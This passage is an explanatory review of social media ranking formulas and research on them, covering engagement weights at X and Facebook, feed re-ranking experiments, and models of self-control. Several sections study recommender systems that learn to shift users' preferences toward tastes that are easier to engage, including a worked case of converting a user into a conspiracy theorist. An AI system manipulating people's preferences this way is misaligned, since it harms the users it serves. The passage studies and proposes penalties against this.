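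The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter's file of weights had changed once since its release, and that platforms often adjust such numbers. It described the heavy weight on negative feedback as a good thing, because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want, but said explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

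Replies have caused X the most trouble, because people reply to posts that make them angry. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* collected the feeds of 715 active American users in September and October 2024 (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match the values they had stated in a questionnaire, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. People's behaviour departed from their stated values in their replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch, though that explanation fits the 2023 numbers.

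In July 2026 X changed the formula for posts by mutual follows (users who follow each other). For an original post by a mutual follow, the weight on a reply rose from 5 to 20. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that X had noticed that information about mutual follows was missing and that reply sections had come to feel like a battleground among strangers (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

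Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of replying to a friend's post and a 5% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation. Counting replies alone, the friend's post used to score 0.10 and the stranger's 0.19, after the 0.75 discount. The friend's post now scores 0.40, so the provocation ranks below it even though X did not penalise the provocation.

Bier later said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called it a "15x boost", but according to JOPR and Foreground Digital, the code adds 15 to the existing weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. X has published no data to support the claimed reduction, and a company's account of its own fix is weak evidence for an effect of that size.

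### Anger on Facebook

Facebook's weights became public through leaks. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry", it gave each one five times the weight of a like. A 2% chance of an angry reaction therefore raised a post's score as much as a 10% chance of a like. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports internal evidence from Facebook that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

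In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook's internal point system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Such weights can change what people post as well as what they see. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the new weights were helping divisive material go viral and so rewarding people for making it. In leaked research from the European Union, political parties complained that the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook and was pushing them towards more extreme policies.

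Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists found users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

In another test the same year, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict which ones they would call bad, and strongly demoted those posts. According to the *New York Times*, which reported on the test in November 2020, people saw less objectionable material but also opened Facebook less often. The company then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. That left more of the objectionable material in feeds but did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

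The second version is a penalised objective with a smaller λ. Facebook in effect set a limit on lost visits, rather than on harm, and accepted whatever reduction in harm fitted within it. Visits are a doubtful measure of what users lost from the stronger demotion, because some people who opened the app less often may have missed something they valued, while others may have been glad of the free time.

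### A theory of choosing weights

At most platforms, employees choose the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Milli and colleagues offer a theory of how to choose them. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the system ranks the producers' items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. One item is better for the user, as the user would judge on reflection, and the user gains when that item comes first.

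Three properties of a behaviour matter in the model. Value-faithfulness is how much more often users perform the behaviour with the better item than with the worse one. People click on good and bad items alike but tend to like only good ones, so a like is more faithful than a click. Noise is the variance in predictions of the behaviour, which tends to be high when data is scarce. Strategy-robustness is how much effort a producer needs to inflate the behaviour, for instance with a clickbait title.

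For the user, the best weight on each behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Suppose the user clicks on the better of two items 30% of the time and the worse one 28%, and likes the better one 10% of the time and the worse one 2%. The gap is 0.02 for clicks and 0.08 for likes, so likes are four times as faithful. But if the variance is 0.001 for predicted clicks and 0.008 for predicted likes, the ratios are 20 and 10, and clicks should get two-thirds of the weight. The better item then ranks first 78% of the time, compared with 75% if the behaviours are weighted by faithfulness alone. If engineers gathered enough data to cut the variance for likes to 0.001, likes should get four-fifths of the weight.

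In this model, how hard a behaviour is to fake does not matter to the user. Each producer puts more effort into manipulating a behaviour the more weight it has and the easier it is to fake. Both producers face the same incentives, so they make equal efforts, which cancel out and leave the ranking unchanged. The producers are worse off because they make this effort without improving their ranking, so weights chosen for their benefit should favour behaviours that are hard to fake.

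That result assumes that an item's true value stays the same however hard its producer works to manipulate the numbers. Milli and colleagues say the result would not hold if effort improved the content. It also would not hold if effort made the content worse, which is what the European parties complained about. When a party turns negative to win more reactions and its rivals do the same, their efforts may cancel out in the ranking, but readers see angrier politics.

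Milli and colleagues also tried the theory on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by how closely it correlated with love. For each month of 2017, they ranked widely viewed links with weights estimated from the month before. The theory's weights, which were mostly on "love" and "wow", produced more user value than either Facebook's five-to-one weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. They also surfaced less misinformation and links from better-quality websites, although nobody had designed them to.

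This suggests that a better measure of V can reduce some harms without any penalty. But the exercise used old data, and no user saw the resulting rankings. The measure of value was also an assumption, since people can love a false story and may not love a grim but important report. Facebook could have replaced the assumption with its user survey results.

### Experiments that re-ranked live feeds

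Until recently, only platforms could test a different ranking on real users. Researchers now do this with browser extensions that reorder a feed before it appears on screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used one on X with 1,256 participants for ten days. The extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down in some participants' feeds and up in others'.

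The first group came to feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and the second about 2 points cooler. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed nothing, because removal might raise concerns about censorship, and that participants could not notice the re-ranking. The second point is less reassuring, because although these participants had agreed to take part in a study, a platform that did the same to everyone would be changing how its users feel about the opposing party in a way they could not detect. The results for the second group suggest that ranking by engagement has the same defect.

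A larger experiment measured what such changes do to use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group, and altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One of the rankings used an explicit penalty:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity.

"Bridging" is an average of predicted qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other terms cover things like insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage. The formula has no term for engagement, such as whether a user would click on a post. It moved posts by about 30% of the length of the list on average, without adding or removing any.

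This ranking reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that rewarded bridging without the penalties had no statistically significant effect, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish how much the penalties contributed. Another ranking, which added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum without demoting harmful posts, reduced polarization by about as much (0.044 standard deviations).

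Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of 1.5 points in the gap on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume every platform is already on the efficient frontier between benefit to society and benefit to business. On X, at least, the new rankings together slightly reduced polarization without reducing time on the site.

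The rankings lowered an index of the quality of users' recent experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news (0.068) and from one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes (0.064). The ranking with the explicit penalty had no significant effect on the index. For user autonomy, this decline matters more than any change in time spent, because people can spend as long as ever on a feed they like less.

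The evidence of an effect on polarization is moderately good. Earlier experiments run with Meta, which cut reshares, demoted like-minded sources or restored chronological feeds, had found none. Stray and colleagues had ten primary outcomes, and ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, though the researchers saw no sign that dropout differed between groups. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt to it. This is plausible because the European parties adapted to Facebook's weights,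 but an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't test it.

All of these rankings require someone to decide which posts count as toxic or hostile. William Brady and colleagues tried to avoid that decision in an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets people install custom feeds. They gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election: one ranked by engagement, one in reverse chronological order, and one that downranked the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. The engagement feed showed people more outrage and political content and made them worse at judging social norms. The other two reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people still enjoyed the platform, according to Northwestern University (2026).

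In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, Brady said the third feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and was about evening out whose voices people hear. The feed judges people instead of individual posts, so a polite user with unusual politics loses part of their audience along with abusive users. The chronological feed also reduced exposure to toxic content, without ranking anyone's opinions.

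## When recommendations change what users want

In the formulas so far, users' tastes stay the same whatever the platform shows them. If recommendations change those tastes, a system that doesn't account for the change can subtract a heavy penalty for harm and still recommend exactly what it would have without the penalty. Chee and colleagues prove this for a platform that never shows anything harmful itself.

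### A penalty that changes nothing

In their model, the platform shows a user a few items. The user either picks one or ignores them all and finds something elsewhere on the internet. Harmful items exist only elsewhere, as when a social network never recommends a fake news site but its users can reach the site anyway. The more appealing the recommendations, the likelier the user is to pick one. A user who goes elsewhere chooses from everything there is, with each item's chances proportional to its appeal. The probability of harm is therefore

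P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × q,

where q is the harmful items' share of the total appeal of everything available. The system maximises P(click) − λP(harm).

Suppose q is 0.1. A list with a 70% chance of a click leaves a 3% chance of harm, and a list with a 60% chance of a click leaves a 4% chance. The first list has a higher chance of a click and a lower chance of harm, so it is better at every λ. While tastes are fixed, the platform cannot change q, so it can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. By Theorem 1, showing the items that appeal most to the user is optimal for every λ of zero or more, so raising λ does not change the recommendations.

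Theorem 1 assumes that the platform never shows harmful items, so it covers only the harm people find after declining the recommendations. If posts in the feed carry their own risks, as A, B and C did in the earlier example, λ changes the ranking even when tastes are fixed. The result is also convenient for platforms, because it equates keeping people on the site with keeping them safe.

### Tastes that drift towards what people consume

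Chee and colleagues then let tastes change. They describe each user and each item by a profile, which is a list of numbers, and an item appeals more to a user the better the two profiles match. After each choice, the user's profile u moves towards the chosen item's profile v, while the user's inherent taste u₀ pulls it back:

new u = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u.

This is an attraction model. The weight α sets how strongly people drift towards what they consume, and β sets how strongly their inherent taste holds them. In most of the simulations, β is 0.15, while α is 0.5 for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones.

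On a single scale for violence, a user might have an inherent taste of 0 but keep watching harmless films that score 1. The user's taste would move to 0.5 after the first film and 0.675 after the second, then level off at about 0.77, where the pull of the films balances the pull of the inherent taste. Chee and colleagues call such a resting point a stationary profile, and they judge each recommendation policy by the clicks and harm at the stationary profile it leads to. They prove that exactly one exists if the numbers in the profiles are small enough, and in their simulations users' tastes always settled.

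Now q can change. Recommending harmless films that resemble harmful ones makes the harmful ones more appealing too, so a user who turns down the recommendations is more likely to pick something harmful. The penalty can now affect what the system recommends, provided the system accounts for this change in preferences when it chooses.

An obvious shortcut is to find the best recommendations for the user's present taste, work out the taste they lead to, find the best recommendations for that taste, and so on. By Theorem 3, this can end up arbitrarily far below the best possible score. The software treats the current taste as fixed at each step, so by Theorem 1 it picks whatever is most appealing, and λ again has no effect.

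The proof uses two harmless items with nearly equal appeal, one that resembles a harmful item and one that is roughly its opposite. The software recommends the first because it is slightly more appealing. The user's taste then moves towards both that item and the harmful one, which makes the first item still more appealing, so the software settles on it. The second item would have drawn about as many clicks and led the user away from the harm. The gap in score can be arbitrarily large only because λ can be, since the gap in the probability of harm can never exceed 1.

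Chee and colleagues' method instead calculates how a small change in the recommendations would move the stationary profile, then adjusts the recommendations to improve the long-run score. It may still miss the best policy because the problem isn't convex.

### A simulation with film ratings

They tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each of five genres, they took the 100 films with the most ratings and 100 users, and estimated each user's profile from the ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The system recommended one film at a time, with λ set to 100.

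| Genre | Clicks, assuming fixed tastes | Clicks, allowing for drift | Harm, assuming fixed tastes | Harm, allowing for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Adventure | 0.645 | 0.676 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Comedy | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Fantasy | 0.603 | 0.649 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Science fiction | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.054 | 0.037 |

At λ = 100, avoiding one percentage point of harm counts as much as raising the chance of a click from zero to certainty, yet harm fell and clicks rose in every genre. For science fiction, the probability of harm fell from 0.054 to 0.037 and the probability of a click rose from 0.749 to 0.812. The policy that assumes fixed tastes picks the best film for the taste a user starts with, and its recommendations then change that taste.

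The alternating shortcut did no better than the fixed-taste policy for science fiction. For fantasy, it matched the new method on harm and drew slightly more clicks, so the severe failure in Theorem 3 can happen but isn't the usual outcome. Chee and colleagues report a 77% improvement over random recommendations for science fiction, but the same calculation gives 37% over the fixed-taste policy.

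A simulation with film ratings can't show that anyone's taste would have changed. Only the starting profiles came from the ratings. The researchers assumed that tastes drift and chose how fast, along with the chance that users would look elsewhere. The method's advantage shrank when they gave inherent taste more influence. The measure of harm is also weak, because a "severe" rating is advice for parents, and an adult who enjoys a brutal war film may not be harmed by it.

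If the model is right, it raises a problem for autonomy. The better policy steers people away from harmful films by recommending others they will come to like, and its objective has no term for whether they would welcome the change.

### Experiments on whether feeds change people

Most recent experiments have measured political opinions rather than tastes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) imitated YouTube's interface in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so slow drift remains possible. But the result fits poorly with how fast tastes change in the film simulation, where a single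 harmless film moves a new user's taste halfway towards it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a change in a longer test. The researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable was 25% on the algorithmic feed and 20% on the chronological one. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

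For people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Meta's algorithm could therefore have influenced its users' politics even though earlier experiments found no change when they switched to a chronological feed. These findings call for some caution because people who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default may be easier or harder to influence than other users.

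The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that changing the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect, while changing how much hostility it contains has a measurable effect. This fits the results of the YouTube experiments and of the browser extension that moved hostile posts up or down on X. It fits the seven-week study less well, because opinions changed in that study but hostility did not.

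Behaviour can also change because the recommender has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary moderation campaign meant to promote social good. People behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Someone who looked only at the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

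### Penalising the change itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues are concerned that a recommender system trained to maximise long-run engagement may learn to move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022; earlier version presented in 2021), they propose including the change in users' tastes in the formula.

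Before deploying a new recommender, a platform first has to predict how it would change users' preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so engineers train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, then predicts their next choice using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Engineers can check this prediction against the record. To forecast the new recommender's effect, the software generates the list it would show, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. The average over many simulated futures is the expected shift in preferences.

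The platform also needs a baseline, a course of preferences that it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, natural shifts would be the changes in the preferences of a person who could take in all the available content and decide freely what to make of it. Since no such person exists, the researchers substitute the preference changes of a user who sees random recommendations.

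Their system then gives each chosen item three ratings, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and those they would have had under random recommendations. It maximises the total. Suppose one video's ratings are 9, −2 and −1, and another's are 5, 4 and 4. A system that counts only current preferences picks the first video, while the new objective picks the second by 13 to 6. Adding the three ratings ranks items in the same order as taking the current rating and subtracting a third of its gap with each of the other two, so this is a penalised objective with λ = ⅓ on each gap.

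The experiments used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to engage, which gave the long-term system an incentive to shift users toward those tastes.

| Average total rating of the items chosen | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
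| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system shifted users' tastes into one narrow range, where they were happy with items they would previously have rated at about zero. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both baselines. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The system was trained to raise the other two ratings, so their gains are also less surprising than they look.

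In practice, a platform would have to rely on the prediction model instead of users' true preferences. A penalised system trained only on the model's simulated users did almost as well. Its true total across the three ratings was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The model correctly ranked the unpenalised system lower but estimated its total at 7.17, more than double the true figure. Engineers who relied on the model would have chosen the penalised system but underestimated how much the unpenalised one changed users' preferences.

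### Growth and the choice of baseline

People's tastes also change because they learn something. A music service that leads a listener from pop to jazz over a year can receive as large a penalty as one that leads the same listener to conspiracy podcasts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because any list of safe changes is incomplete.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the random baseline unsatisfactory. They say that analysing what caused a change cannot show whether it was welcome, and that a system has to learn people's preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe site that brought this about would help that author, while one that held every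 user to their initial tastes would prevent a change the author wants.

People also care how their preferences change, so Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) separate permissible changes from manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. For Ashton and Franklin, permission distinguishes self-development from manipulation. They reject Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation has to be hidden, because a person can understand exactly how an influence works and still be manipulated by it. On their view, disclosure isn't enough to make a feed that changes users' tastes acceptable.

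Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that systems ask users for consent before changing their preferences. A system that can predict how a recommendation will change someone could warn them first, much as film classifications warn audiences. It could also tell users what it thinks they like, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals for some other reason could correct it. They concede that a system might first change users' higher preferences and then obtain their genuine consent. They expect those preferences to be harder to change, since a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but they do not say how much harder.

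Users also give consent before a system changes them, but live with the consequences afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the conflict with Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates seeing conspiracy material at −100, but once converted he would rate each further showing at +100. After three showings the total is +100, so a system that maximises his satisfaction at the time of each showing will convert him. Bob now would never want to see the material, even if he became a believer, but once converted he would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both standards.

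The arithmetic would be the same if the conspiracy material were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and came to love, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish corruption from education. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's, at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
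| The user's, at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's, at the start | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The user's, as it would have been without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people improve on that |
| The user's, at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The user's, about the next step alone | Clickbait still pays, and long-term plans are impossible |
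| One judgement chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every judgement the user might come to hold | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The table includes both baselines from the 2022 paper. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, a system that serves those preferences will keep him one and draw him back if he drifts away. Serving initial preferences can even encourage a change that the person will regret. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to write and then keep him at it while he is miserable.

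The last standard in the table allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system at all. A language course would pass if the learner wanted it before and was glad of it afterwards. But the standard rules out Bob's piano lessons, because he hates them at the start.

It is also unclear what "no system" means for a feed. It could be an empty screen, random posts or a chronological list. On X, the algorithm partly shapes even a chronological list, because the list includes accounts that the algorithm led people to follow. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the comparison can be hard to define, and advise extra caution about influence in those cases.

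These objections do not justify leaving the shift out of the formula. As the 2022 paper points out, an ordinary engagement score already assigns zero value to changing people's preferences. The 2024 paper adds that people often help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of whose wants count. Both points support using a rough baseline to flag recommenders that shift people's preferences unusually far, so that engineers can examine them closely. They give less support to software that automatically resists every such shift, because it would also hold back the jazz listener.

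### What people learn about themselves from a feed

Brown gives a reason to value some of these changes. Brown argues that authenticity requires self-understanding as well as acting on the desires one endorses, and a feed can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House has described realising that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. A system that penalised departures from her initial viewing might have left those recommendations out. It could not have determined from her clicks alone whether her tastes were changing or she was noticing tastes she already had.

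The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself in this way. Algorithms generalise from groups, and Doyle thinks that people fail to make up their own minds when they accept such a generalisation as the answer to what they feel or want. Brown replies that the Netflix recommendations led House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to Netflix.

Users can also change their behavior because they misunderstand why they were shown something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her family. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain whether "users like you" means people who behave like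 the user or people who live nearby, though engineers still struggle to explain the most complex models.

Giving users more control could make discoveries like House's rarer, because someone who specifies every playlist in advance is unlikely to ask for one they don't yet know they want. Brown proposes that the platform tell a user that they often engage with posts popular in the LGBTQ+ community, and ask whether they would like more. That comes close to the consent Ashton and Franklin propose, because the user decides whether to follow the change.

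## Clicks, considered preferences and self-control

People can want conflicting things even when their tastes stay the same. Someone scrolling at one in the morning may want to see the next video and also want to be asleep. A ranking formula gives that video a single value, V, so its designer has to decide which of those desires V should measure.

Most platforms rely mainly on behaviour. The justification comes from the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer, and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. A group of economists argue in Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* that the same logic underlies measures such as time spent on YouTube and swipes on Tinder, though companies don't say so. Behaviour is also easy to record, and a platform that follows it doesn't have to judge what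 is good for its users.

The main alternative to relying on clicks is to ask people what they want, for instance in a survey. Their answers are stated preferences, which can differ from their considered preferences, or what they want on reflection. A survey answer may be the best available evidence of a considered preference, but some people tap an answer without thinking, just to dismiss the question.

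Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party to explain why behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. If a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of salad, a refill would probably be fine. But if the guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, they may be delighted by a refill, or they may have been hoping that the bowl would go away. Even a host who cares about the guest can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. For the same reason, the platform in their model makes mistakes even though its only goal is its users' welfare, not profit.

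### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self that looks ahead. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and if it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

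The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item until it loses interest, and nothing after that. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that the user could spend on something else, which is worth W. The reflective self would like to leave as soon as it loses interest, but it has to wait for an item that fails to tempt the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse.

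A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). Each wanted item adds v̄ − W to welfare and each unwanted one subtracts W, so

expected items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Raising p makes the visit longer and the user worse off. Suppose an item is worth 3 to the reflective self, the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.5.

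| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items wanted | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 would triple the length of visits but reduce the user's welfare from 4 to 0. At 0.85, a visit would leave the user worse off by about 1.7, so the reflective self would never open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the most engaging feed always leaves the user with no gain. They think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

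A six-item visit can also leave the user better off. If nothing hooks the impulsive self and better content raises q from 0.5 to 5/6, the user again sees six items on average, but welfare is 12 instead of 0.

Gripping content may also be better content. Suppose v̄ rises with p, so that v̄ = 3 + p. Welfare then rises from 4 at p = 0 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29, before falling to zero at about p = 0.85, where the user sees nearly eight items a visit. A platform that removed all gripping content would therefore leave this user slightly worse off than one that kept a little of it.

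Longer visits can also come with lower welfare when the user isn't impulsive. With p at zero, if each item is worth 1.5 and holds the reflective self's interest with a probability of 0.8, a visit lasts five items and welfare is 2.5, compared with two items and a welfare of 4 in the first row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that whenever the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the user, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest longer with less valuable items. Maximising engagement works well if little of the content is moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

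Screen design also affects how often the impulsive self takes over. Suppose a site offers a menu of videos and each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self. With one thumbnail, the impulsive self takes over 20% of the time, and with five it does so 67% of the time. A team that sets menu length by testing which version people watch most will often choose a longer menu than is good for users. This doesn't always happen, because a longer menu can also make the reflective self less willing to stay, for fear of getting hooked.

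Platforms could use other evidence to judge how much users value content and how hard they find it to stop watching. If satisfaction in surveys rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the harder of the two to stop watching. Longer visits by fewer people are another warning sign that users have trouble stopping.

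### How much social media use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of the problem's size, attributing 31% of social media use to self-control problems. Its 2020 experiment included about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to a later Brookings Institution policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. One part of the experiment temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them limit their own future screen time.

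People kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using it is a habit. The limits also reduced use substantially. This is evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who expected to make the right choice tomorrow would gain nothing by limiting that choice today. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results to estimate how much use self-control problems cause. The 31% estimate therefore depends on the model as well as the experiment, and it measures excess time without identifying which posts people regret.

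People who overuse social media on that scale may still be better off with it than without it. In the numerical example, 31% of a visit is unwanted when p is about 0.47, but the visit still provides a welfare of 3.1 out of a possible 4. The comparison is rough because the two models define excess use differently.

Allcott and colleagues also found that people tend to overlook how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. The two-selves model understates the problem because it assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how much time a visit will waste. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.85 expects a welfare of 3 from opening the app and ends up with −1.7. That user may keep coming back, so a platform can't assume that people who return are better off for it.

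### Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, hiding them from view while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

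Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but people rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side.

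Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets. Compared with the algorithm's feed, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content.

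But almost all of the reduction in partisan content came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that matches what users say they want can therefore be more pleasant for them without protecting people they dislike from hostility, and it may show them fewer opposing views.

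Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas favouring one's own race or religion may be more reflexive. If they are right, asking people to reflect will reduce some biases but leave political ones largely intact.

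A small change removed much of the side effect. Users could give only three answers, so many tweets had equal scores, and Milli and colleagues had broken these ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostile material and didn't show people more from their own side. This change doesn't lower the feed's stated value, since it only reorders tweets that the user wants equally. Subtracting a small enough penalty from the scores of hostile tweets would do the same.

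The feed was simulated, and nobody used it. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

### Surveys inside live feeds

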